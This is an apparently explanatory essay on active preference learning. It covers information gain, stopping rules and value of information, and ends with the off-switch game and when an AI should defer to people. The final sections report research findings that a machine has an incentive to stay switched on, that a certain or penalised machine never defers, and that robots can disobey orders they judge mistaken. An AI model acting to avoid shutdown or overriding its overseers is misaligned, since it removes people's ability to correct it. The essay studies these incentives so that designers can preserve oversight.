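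The rule did badly when Houlsby and colleagues tested it on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two categories. On many real datasets it did as well as BALD, which they take as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. This gives little reason to trust the rule on moral questions, where people often reverse their own answers.

Using a committee of models to choose questions can have the same fault. The learner draws several reward functions from its posterior and asks the question on which their votes are most evenly divided. If half of them give "A" a probability of 0.51 and the other half give it 0.49, the vote is evenly split, but the answer would provide only 0.0003 bits of information.

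Volume removal, once a popular method for teaching robots, fails more strangely. It looks for the question whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the hypotheses before the learner rescales the total to 1. For a choice between two options, the expected amount removed is

1 − P(A)² − P(B)²,

where P(A) and P(B) are the learner's predictions for the two answers. The maximum is 0.5, and any question with P(A) = 0.5 reaches it. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that a choice between two identical options is therefore an optimal question by this measure. The person picks at random, every hypothesis loses half its probability, and rescaling puts everything back where it was.

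Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the problem with two questions. In one, both answers are equally likely whatever the person values. In the other, half of the hypotheses make "A" almost certain and the other half make "B" almost certain. Volume removal gives both questions the top score, while information gain gives the first 0 bits and the second nearly 1. Suppose a robot wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, and speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally likely. Using volume removal, it would ask whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question divides the possibilities in half, but the owner cannot tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues add that volume removal had worked well in practice only because the top-scoring question is hard to find. Programs tended to settle for lower-scoring questions, which were more informative.

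One study compared the two methods with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people on a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method a question came from. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also saw the resulting behaviour and preferred what the robot had learned from the information-gain questions. Information gain favours easy questions because it subtracts a term that is small when the person can answer confidently.

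Choosing the best question at each step may not produce the best interview overall. If the assistant asks two people the question about A and B, it gains 0.46 bits in total, less than twice the 0.28 bits from one answer, because the second answer partly repeats the first. Bıyık and colleagues use these diminishing returns to bound the loss from choosing one question at a time. With a finite list of questions, a learner that always takes the best next one gets at least 90 per cent of the information in the best possible sequence if it can ask about 2.3 times as many questions. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, point out that when many questions are sent out at once, the highest-scoring ones are often near-duplicates, so their method also makes the batch varied.

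Information gain counts every bit about the reward function equally, even bits that will never affect a decision. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) argues that reducing entropy over the parameters is the wrong target for a learner with some other goal.

### When the noise model is wrong

Both terms of the information gain come from the choice model, so a wrong model makes the learner ask the wrong questions as well as misread the answers. The 0.28 bits for patients A and B assumes that the rationality parameter β is 1. If people are more consistent and β is 2, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and the question is worth 0.68 bits. If β is 0.5, the probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33, and the question is worth 0.08 bits.

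Suppose β is really 2, but the assistant assumes 1. It will mistake evidence in the answer for noise, so it will pass over this question and watch a doctor at work instead if it expects 0.4 bits from that. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) examined a similar case, in which people were much more reliable at comparisons than at demonstrations. A default value of β underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, and the quality of the learned reward depended strongly on using the right value to choose the questions.

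Some methods are less sensitive. In a simulation, *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) added random errors of up to 1, 2 or 3 to β while its program was selecting conversations and annotators, and the results stayed stable. But the errors were never negative, so the simulation only tested overestimating how consistent people are, not underestimating it.

The opposite mistake is to treat persistent disagreement as evidence about a shared value. As the 55 to 45 split showed, an assistant that assumes a single reward function can become nearly certain of one rule by chance, and it then stops asking about the cases that divide people. If there are two equally large, firm camps, one answer has about a one in three chance of leading by four or more after ten people. The assistant then scores the next question about A and B at less than 0.005 bits and moves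 on to another topic. Asking some people twice would have exposed the camps, but a learner that assumes there are no camps assigns no extra value to repeat questions.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts unreliable answers only when the reward gap is small, so it can also be wrong about which questions are hard. According to Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, people also give ambiguous, low-confidence answers about items that are entirely unlike each other. A learner could easily mistake such a pair for an excellent question. They propose a choice model that allows for low confidence when items are either very similar or very different.

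Flanigan and Si simulated people who were sometimes torn or indifferent but had to choose anyway. In those cases, some relied on their most important priority, some were biased and some chose at random, while a learner using BALD assumed a different pattern. The learner's accuracy suffered badly on some measures and modestly on others. Such indecision seems common. Flanigan and Si found hesitation, self-correction or similar signs in 18 of 20 interviews from an earlier kidney study.

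### Comparisons with random questions

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) contains the broadest test of these problems for moral questions. Simulated people choose between two cases by weighing between 3 and 15 features, and three learners ask them up to 50 questions. One learner asks at random, one uses BALD, and the third asks about the pair closest to its current boundary between the two answers, which is nearly the same as asking the question with the least predictable answer. The final measure is how well each learner predicts 1,000 new choices, averaged over 50 simulated people.

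When people kept to the usual assumptions, both active learners did better than random questioning. The researchers then broke the assumptions in several ways.

| What the simulated people did | Where active choice still helped | Where it did no better than random, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their priorities partway through | BALD, with 5 features | Both methods in many cases with 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 questions |
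| Followed if-then rules instead of weights | BALD, slightly, with many features | Both methods, with few features |
| Weighed features in combination | Both methods, with few combinations | Little advantage with many combinations |
| Made slips after weighing the options | BALD, even with heavy noise | The boundary method, with heavy noise |
| Used slightly different weights each time | At most when the variation was small | Both methods, at almost every level of variation |

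An active learner bases each new question on earlier answers, which explains the first row. If the person's priorities have since changed, the learner asks about the wrong things. Random questions do not depend on earlier answers. Some simulated people ended up using only their most important feature, and some real participants in the later kidney study similarly moved towards simpler rules.

The last two rows concern two kinds of noise that look the same in a single answer. BALD handles slips well because its second term accounts for them. When the weights themselves vary, the standard model assumes the wrong source of noise, and choosing questions carefully gains almost nothing. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to early answers or allowing for more kinds of decision rule, but a designer would have to know which problem to expect. They tested the methods only in simulations,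 not on real people, so a hospital cannot use the results to determine which row applies to it.

Results from chatbot training raise similar doubts. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random selection with a method that picks prompts by the model's uncertainty and then filters them by the gap in reward. With the same label budget for both methods, it found random selection hard to beat.

### Why close calls are still needed

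The preference for easy questions seems to conflict with a result in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021). In their example, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating somebody who is not having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat somebody who is. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so c represents how the doctor weighs one mistake against the other.

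If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would make the same decisions whatever their c, and no number of observations would reveal it. Borderline patients do reveal it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how common patients are whose probability of a heart attack is close to c. Suppose patients are spread evenly over all probabilities, so that p is 1. An observer who wants to be within 0.05 with 95 per cent probability needs about 74 decisions. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, the number rises to about 740. They also prove that no other method could do much better in general.

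This agrees with information gain once we separate two senses of "hard". A case can be hard because the diagnosis is uncertain or because the doctor is unsure what to do. Suppose the doctor's c is either 0.2 or 0.4, with equal probability, and a patient has a 30 per cent chance of a heart attack. The diagnosis is very uncertain, but c determines the decision, since a doctor with c = 0.2 treats and one with c = 0.4 does not. Watching the decision therefore provides a full bit of information about c. The uncertainty that helps here is about the patient's heart, and the doctor may be clear about their own priorities.

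The conflict returns when an observer wants a precise estimate, because that requires patients very close to the doctor's threshold. Laidlaw and Russell's basic theorem assumes the doctor decides consistently even there. They extend it to doctors who systematically ignore some of the evidence, but if the observer does not know which evidence, the number of decisions needed can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. A doctor whose choices near the threshold were close to random would slow the task further.

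Close comparisons can nevertheless deserve most of the questions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) analyses a learner that must identify the preferred option in each of several unrelated comparisons. Suppose there are ten, nine with a reward gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. A learner that reduces uncertainty evenly across them needs on the order of 1,000 answers, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A learner that also favours comparisons with small estimated gaps needs on the order of 110 in total, because it settles the nine clear cases quickly and spends the rest of its questions on the close one. But if the gap in the tenth comparison is exactly zero, as it would be for a Bradley-Terry learner facing an evenly split public, the second learner will never stop asking about it.

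### Sending different uncertainties to different places

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) applies the distinction between the two terms to chatbot training. Its system uses 20 reward models that share most of their parameters. For each prompt, the chatbot writes 20 replies and each reward model votes for the best. If the votes are widely spread compared with those for other prompts in the batch, the system requests a label from an outside judge. Otherwise, the reward models provide the label. A separate filter removes pairs of replies that the individual reward models find too close to call, typically those with a probability between 0.29 and 0.71. The spread of the votes is a proxy for doubt that a label could remove, and the filter is meant to catch the noise that would remain.

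The table shows how many labels AERO and three other methods obtained from the judge, and how often an AI evaluator preferred the trained chatbot to a fixed reference model, after a correction for length.

| Chatbot | AERO | SEA | COPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31,500 labels, 15.3% | 45,300 labels, 14.2% | 64,000 labels, 12.5% | 64,000 labels, 12.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27,300 labels, 11.7% | 45,300 labels, 11.5% | 64,000 labels, 11.1% | 64,000 labels, 8.8% |
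| Llama-3-8B | 18,300 labels, 44.4% | 27,300 labels, 44.4% | 38,400 labels, 38.9% | 38,400 labels, 40.5% |

AERO needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer labels than SEA, the strongest of the other methods, and fewer than half as many as online DPO, which asks about every prompt. The saving in labels is the main result, because AERO's Llama results are too close to SEA's to show that it produced better chatbots. The saving came from choosing the right prompts. When the researchers sent the same share of prompts to the judge at random, the chatbot did worse at every budget they compared. The filter for close calls made only a small difference.

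Of 6,381 self-supplied labels checked, 23.6 per cent differed from what the judge would have said. Singhal and colleagues limit the effect of these errors by never training the reward models on their own labels, although the chatbot does learn from them.

The judge in these experiments was a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same question, so the experiments provide little evidence about human disagreement. With real annotators, a pair of replies that split people into two firm camps would push every reward model towards a probability of 0.5. The filter would then discard the pair as noise, even though repeating the question a few times could have shown which people preferred which reply. The system also misses uncertainty when all 20 models agree about a case that the data do not settle, because it treats the case as known and does not ask anyone about it.

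### When every question scores zero

If we consider all three hypotheses again, with the original prior of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the question about A and B provides an expected 0.27 bits of information, all of it from separating H2 from the other two. Once "A" answers lead by five, the same question provides less than a thousandth of a bit. It never helps separate H1 from H3, which differ only about the far future. Under those two hypotheses, the answer is uncertain by 0.72 bits, and it would be just as uncertain if the assistant knew which of the two was right, so subtracting one uncertainty from the other gives zero. The same is true of every other question about present-day patients. Repeating questions or permitting abstentions does not help if the two hypotheses predict the responses equally well.

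An assistant that looked for unpredictable answers would keep asking about contested patients, since they would still be available, and would not detect a problem. With information gain, the assistant's scores would fall towards zero while 0.92 bits of uncertainty about H1 and H3 remained. A designer could tell from this combination that the assistant needed another kind of question.

Sometimes a suitable question is easy to find. Flanigan and Si describe a person who mainly wants a policy to treat two recipients equally, but also has a slight preference for their own family. Comparisons of single cases reveal nothing about the first priority, so a learner infers only the second and recommends giving everything to the family. If equality has 90 per cent of the weight, this policy falls short of the best one by 0.85, on a scale where the worst possible policy falls short by 0.9. Flanigan and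 Si propose asking people directly about their priorities, either in words or through structured questions, and then interpreting their choices in light of their answers.

To separate H1 from H3, the new question has to concern the distant future. At odds of two to one, a question answered "A" with probability 0.8 under H1 and 0.2 under H3 would be worth 0.25 bits, about as much as the first question about A and B, provided that people's answers reflect their values. If the designer thinks there is only a one in ten chance that they do, and otherwise expects random answers, the question is worth about 0.002 bits. The assistant's existing data cannot show which figure is right.

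Lazzati and Metelli offer a way to compare kinds of feedback without putting probabilities on the remaining hypotheses. They score each kind by how much it is certain to reduce the worst possible error, whatever the answer. In the earlier drug example, where the weight w of a future life-year could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best estimate of the net benefit of restriction could be wrong by up to 75 life-years. Another question about today's patients would leave that figure unchanged. A trustworthy answer on whether w is above one-half would cut it to 37.5 either way. Asking whether w is above two-thirds is only certain to cut it to 50, so that question scores lower, even though a trustworthy answer would settle whether to restrict the drug.

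## When should a learner stop asking?

The hospital assistant pays for each answer with a doctor's time, so at some point another question is not worth the interruption. Bıyık and colleagues, who compared information gain with volume removal, also proved a rule for when to stop. Each question Q has a cost c(Q), which can reflect how long it takes to answer, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the options are to interpret. The learner looks for the question with the highest

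information gain − c(Q),

and it should stop if and only if that highest value is negative.

The doctor's time has to be measured in bits, so a designer must decide how many bits a minute of it is worth. If that comes to 0.05 bits per question, the assistant should ask its first question about patients A and B, which gains 0.27 bits. It should stop once "A" answers outnumber "B" answers by five, because the same question then gains less than 0.001 bits.

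### Why the rule looks only one question ahead

If no single question is worth asking, no series of questions is either. Bıyık and colleagues show this using submodularity, the formal name for the diminishing returns described earlier. On average, asking a question after others have been answered gains no more than asking it now. If the best question available has a net gain of −0.02 bits, a list of ten questions has a net gain of at most ten times that, or −0.2 bits. If the best question has a net gain of zero or more, asking it loses nothing on average.

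This proof assumes a list of questions fixed in advance, whereas a learner can decide what to ask after hearing each answer. Suppose the assistant gives H1 (life-years) a probability of 0.9 and H2 (the worst off) 0.1, and each question carries a penalty of 0.12 bits. The question about A and B would gain 0.105 bits, so under the rule the assistant stops. But a surprising "B" would lower the probability of H1 to 0.69, and asking the same question again would then gain 0.24 bits. Asking once, and again only after a "B", has an expected net gain of about 0.016 bits, so the assistant stops slightly too early here if it follows the rule.

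Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, restate the theorem but concede that information gain is not "adaptive submodular", the stronger property that would cover plans that adapt to the answers. They also drop the guarantee for choosing the best question at each step. The earlier figure of 90 per cent of the information with 2.3 times as many questions applies only to lists fixed in advance.

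*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) reports tests of the stopping rule in four simulated environments, including driving, throwing and reaching with a robot arm. Each question carried a penalty, which was smaller when the two options differed mainly in one feature, since such questions are easier to interpret. The researchers used 100 simulated users to set the overall size of the penalty so that questioning would end roughly where the learned reward stopped improving. With 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total penalty was highest. A uniform penalty gave similar results. The early stopping in the example above may therefore matter little in practice, but the tests scored the rule on the quantity it was designed to maximise, and no real person judged whether it had stopped at a good time.

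### Finished or stuck?

The rule makes a learner stop asking when it has no uncertainty left about the answer, but also when no question will reduce the uncertainty that remains. If the rule requires each question to have an expected information gain of more than 0.01 bits, the assistant would stop in all three of these situations.

| What the assistant believes | Uncertainty left | Removed by the best next question | Removed by unlimited questions |
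|---|---|---|---|
| H1 99.9%, H2 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.001 bits | 0.01 bits |
| H1 67%, H3 33% | 0.92 bits | 0 | 0 |
| H1 50%, H2 50%, and answers are nearly random | 1 bit | 0.0003 bits | 1 bit |

In the first row, the assistant has finished learning. In the second, it cannot learn whether H1 or H3 is right, because they differ only about the far future. In the third, people choose "A" 51 per cent of the time under H1 and 49 per cent under H2. The assistant could learn which is right, but it would need more than 8,000 answers to reach odds of 1,000 to 1.

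A designer can tell these situations apart by comparing the remaining uncertainty with the amount that the available questions could ever remove. The learner has finished if little uncertainty remains, and it is stuck if much remains but the questions could remove almost none of it. The next question's score can't separate these situations, because it is close to zero in every row. With a short list of hypotheses, the designer can check which of them predict the same answers to every available question. With a longer list, a program can draw a hypothesis from the posterior, simulate a long run of answers, update on them and record the entropy that remains. The average over many runs estimates the irreducible part, as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines it.

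The result holds only for the feedback channels in the simulation, so "stuck" should mean unable to learn more from these questions. The test also depends on the learner's own list of hypotheses. If nobody had thought to include H3, the assistant would have almost no uncertainty left and would appear to have finished.

### What an answer is worth

Bits do not show whether an answer would improve a decision. The value of information, which decision theorists developed in the 1960s, measures that improvement directly. In the form used by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, it is

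average over possible answers of (best expected payoff after the answer) − best expected payoff now.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this quantity is never negative for someone who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' theorem. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

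Suppose the assistant would recommend treatment if it had to decide now. It can still recommend treatment after any answer, so its best option then is at least as good as that. The expected payoff of always recommending treatment, averaged over the possible answers, equals its expected payoff now. Choosing after hearing the answer therefore does at least as well on average as choosing now, and it does better only if some answer would change the recommendation.

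Good's theorem applies only when information is free and asking for it does not change the situation. Asking a grieving family a second question about organ donation, for example, might turn a yes into a no. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to evidence that is itself uncertain, but *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs.

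### When the most informative question is worthless

Information gain and value of information can rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose a patient is both the worst off and the one who would gain the most life-years. The assistant thinks H1 and H2 are equally likely, and both favour treating this patient. It also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the patient dreads a side effect so much that treatment would be worth −20 to them. Otherwise, treatment would be worth 5.

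| Question | Information gain | Expected payoff without the answer | Expected payoff with it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is H1 or H2 right? | 1 bit | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Does the patient dread the side effect? | 0.47 bits | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 |

The table assumes that either question would get a fully reliable answer. A learner that chose the question expected to yield the most bits of information would ask the first one, whose answer cannot affect the treatment.

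*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to two drug treatments for Parkinson's disease. The treatments affect 13 outcomes, such as tremor, sleep and hallucinations, and clinicians compare pairs of outcome profiles to show how they weigh these outcomes. BALD, the standard information-gain method, chooses the questions that reveal most about the clinicians' preferences as a whole. The new method chooses those that reveal most about the probability, for each type of patient, that a clinician would prefer the result of the first drug to the result of the second. If that probability is above one-half, the first drug is the better choice. A question scores zero if its answer would reveal nothing about this probability, even if the answer is very uncertain.

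The test of the method used a partly simulated cohort of 2,000 patients and a simulated clinician. The table gives the average squared error in the target quantity after 80 comparisons, in thousandths. EPIG is a method for predicting the clinician's answers about the relevant patients.

| Difference between the drugs | Random questions | BALD | EPIG | Targeted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
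| Mild | 10.6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Strong | 24.3 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

With a mild difference between the drugs, the loss from choosing the wrong one was also about a quarter of BALD's. When the drugs were nearly equivalent, choosing questions to inform the decision made no difference. The method still measures information in bits, though about a more useful quantity, and it stops after a fixed number of questions. It models a single average clinician, so it would not detect the camps among clinicians that repeated questions can reveal.

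### Stopping rules that count the stakes

Dong and colleagues use the value of information as a stopping rule for language models. The model subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, asks the question with the highest result, and acts when no result is positive. In one test it had to guess an animal, for a reward of 1, or diagnose a disease, for a reward of 10. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a rule based on confidence would have stopped. Across 20 combinations of task, model and penalty, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18.

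The model that asked questions did worse when the penalty for asking was high. At the highest penalty in one series of tests, it scored −0.96, while a model that asked nothing scored 0. A learner with accurate probabilities would not do worse on average than one that asks nothing, so the models probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence was less reliable for diseases than for animals.

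Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add the possibility that a user will correct a mistake afterwards. An assistant that can act and then be corrected may not need to ask first. In their tests on ambiguous questions, a version that maximised information gain was about as accurate as the value-of-information method but asked more questions. When simulated users could correct wrong answers, the value-of-information method asked less and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections. This saving depends on corrections being easy to make, and nobody will be able to correct today's hospital three centuries from now.

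### A decision that no available answer can improve

Suppose the assistant has to advise on the drug that becomes less effective with use, and it assigns probability 2/3 to H1 and 1/3 to H3. Assuming the two hypotheses share a common scale, restricting the drug is worth 6 if H1 is right and −9 if H3 is right. Leaving the present prescribing rules in place is worth 0.

| | If H1 is right | If H3 is right | Expected payoff |
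|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the drug | 6 | −9 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn which is right, then choose | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Perfect information would add 3 to the expected payoff. Questions about present-day patients add 0, because no answer changes the odds between H1 and H3. If asking them lowers the payoff even slightly, the assistant should stop asking and restrict the drug. The gap between 3 and 0 also shows that the assistant is stuck, because a learner that had finished would gain almost nothing even from perfect information.

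A question about the distant future could be worth much more. If people answered "A" with probability 0.8 under H1 and 0.2 under H3, one answer would add 1.6 to the expected payoff. But if there is only a one in ten chance that the answers reflect people's values, and they are otherwise random, a single answer adds nothing, even though the information gain is about 0.002 bits. Restriction is the better choice whenever the probability of H1 is above 0.6, and that probability would still be 0.64 after a "B".

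Three "B"s in a row would lower H1 to 0.58 and reverse the recommendation. So several answers can be valuable together even when each is worthless alone, and a rule that calculates the value of only one question at a time can stop too early. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method. Looking further ahead changes nothing for questions about present-day patients, because any number of those questions is worth zero.

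### The cost of never stopping

Many systems ask questions until their confidence passes a threshold. An assistant that had to be 95 per cent sure of one hypothesis would never advise on the drug, because the probability of H1 would stay at 67 per cent. If each question reduced the payoff by 0.01, a hundred questions would cancel the whole expected gain of 1. Meanwhile, the hospital would go on prescribing the drug freely, as it would if the assistant had recommended doing nothing.

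Dong and colleagues measured this effect with models that asked a fixed number of questions. Scores rose with the first few questions, then fell as the drawbacks of asking outweighed the benefits. In a simulation of household cooking tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method satisfied about as many of the user's preferences as a program that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

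### What to do when stuck

Acting on the average gives the highest expected payoff in the table, but it loses 9 in one case out of three. It also depends on the prior. A designer who started with equal odds between H1 and H3 would calculate an expected payoff of −1.5 for restriction and leave the rules alone. No answer about present-day patients could show which prior was right. A worst-case rule would avoid that dependence, but it would reject restriction simply because restriction could lose 9.

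The assistant could also wait or choose a reversible option. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over time, and the hospital can review its policy after a tenth of the period. By then, a new kind of evidence may have settled whether H1 or H3 is right.

| Choice | Expected payoff if no new evidence can arrive | Expected payoff with a 10% chance of decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the drug permanently | 1 | 1 |
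| Restrict it now and review | 1 | 1.27 |
| Do nothing now and review | 0.9 | 1.17 |

Keeping the decision open helps only if the hospital might learn something before the review. Waiting does worse than a reversible restriction here because it gives up the expected benefit of the first tenth. The real difference could be larger, since a hospital can lift a restriction but cannot restore a drug that has stopped working. Restriction is not fully reversible either, because some patients may die without the drug.

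Finally, the assistant could hand the decision to a person. This would add 3 to the expected payoff if the person knew which hypothesis was right, and nothing if the person had the same odds and information as the assistant. An answer can also change what the assistant is allowed to do, and *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts such a change in authorisation among the possible benefits of asking. If a hospital board approves the restriction, the assistant learns nothing about H1 or H3, but it may gain permission to do something it had no right to do alone.

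## Why would an uncertain machine defer to a person?

Uncertainty about values can give a machine a reason to let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this reason in a simple model of a robot with an off switch. It starts from the premise that a machine pursuing almost any goal has an incentive to stay switched on, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off.

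The robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. Its only aim is to benefit that person, but it has only a probability distribution over U. It has three options:

- act at once, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the person either allows it, yielding U, or switches the robot off, yielding 0.

Suppose the person knows U and chooses well. They will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Without asking, the robot can do no better than the larger of its expected value for U and 0. The advantage of waiting is therefore

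E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. This difference is never negative. If the action looks good on average, acting and waiting give different results only when U is negative, because the person then prevents a loss. The advantage is the probability that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm. If the action looks bad on average, the advantage is the probability that it is beneficial multiplied by the average benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with Good's theorem that free information never hurts on average, since the person's decision tells the robot whether U is positive.

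The argument depends on the link between the person's decision and U. If the switch went off at random, like a power cut, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example from Russell. An assistant program can book its user an expensive hotel. The booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If the program asks first, the user approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because it avoids the bookings with negative value, which make up 40 per cent of cases and are worth −20 on average.

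| Range of U | Chance that booking is a mistake | Book at once | Ask first | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −20 to 80 | 20% | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

All four ranges are equally wide, so the program is as unsure of the exact value in the last row as in the first. But in the last row it is certain that booking does no harm, so it has no reason to ask. The advantage of asking also disappears if the average stays at 10 and the range narrows, falling from 3.3 for a range of −20 to 40 to 0 for a range of 0 to 20.

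Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer only if resolving it could change the machine's decision. The hospital assistant doesn't know whether H1 or H3 is right, but the same treatment is best for patients alive today under both hypotheses, so this doubt gives it no reason to consult anyone about them. When the decision concerns the drug that loses its power, the assistant does have a reason to consult someone who knows which hypothesis is right.

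A designer could try to strengthen this incentive by making a machine less certain than its evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this increased the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### The person has to know more

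Asking adds nothing if the person has the same information and odds as the machine, but in practice each may know something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code to delete a user's files. The user knows which operating system version the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

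| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If it never asks, it does best by running only the legacy code, for an average of 0.5. The best policy is to run legacy code without asking and ask about modern code, for an average of 1.75. So a machine that shares the user's goals will sometimes act without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

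Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the machine's observations add nothing to what the person already knows. If the person's observations add nothing to the machine's, the machine never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 and two types of code, if the user knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask before running the code. If the user knows the full number, the assistant should run one type without asking and ask only about the other, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33. The user can then infer the type of code from being asked, and knows enough to use that information. Always deferring becomes optimal again if the machine can tell the person everything it has observed, but if it can share only part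 of this, it can end up deferring less than if it could share nothing.

### The person has to answer reliably

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the exact trade-off:

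advantage of waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, averaged over the robot's beliefs. C is the probability that the person overrides what the robot would otherwise have done. The robot does better to wait if it is very uncertain and the person's decisions track U closely, but not if it has a strong expectation and the person often overrides it for no good reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any beliefs and any kind of irrationality, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

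In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove similar results for a machine that learns a person's preferences from a set of comparisons before it decides whether to defer.

| | Machine certain of the person's preferences | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person always picks the better option | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
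| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if the doubt outweighs the errors |

With a fallible person, then, a machine that uses only its single best guess about their preferences will never defer.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that learns a person's preferences from their orders. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot can carry it out or do something else. If the robot's model is right, acting on its average estimate of the person's preferences does at least as well as blind obedience, and the two are equally good only if the person never makes mistakes. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only optimal orders. When the person was more error-prone, the robot's eventual advantage over blind obedience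 was larger but took longer to appear.

These gains depend on the robot's model of what people care about. If the model lacked a feature that mattered to people, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. For example, an assistant whose model left out how badly off patients are would treat a doctor's orders to help the worst off as errors. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient than necessary, which is a much safer mistake.

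Milli and colleagues propose a test for features missing from a robot's model of a person's preferences. The robot obeys ten orders. For each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether the estimate recommends the ordered action. With one common estimation method, it nearly always should, so frequent mismatches suggest that the model is missing something and that the robot should keep obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. But it could not detect a feature that had not affected anyone's orders, such as H3's treatment of the far future.

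### Asking has to be cheap

The hotel program should stop asking if a question makes the user worse off by more than 8. If the value of the booking lies between −10 and 90, that threshold is only 0.5. Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking carries any penalty, a machine with no uncertainty will never defer, even to a person who never makes mistakes. They conclude that people who want to remain in charge should not penalise a machine for consulting them.

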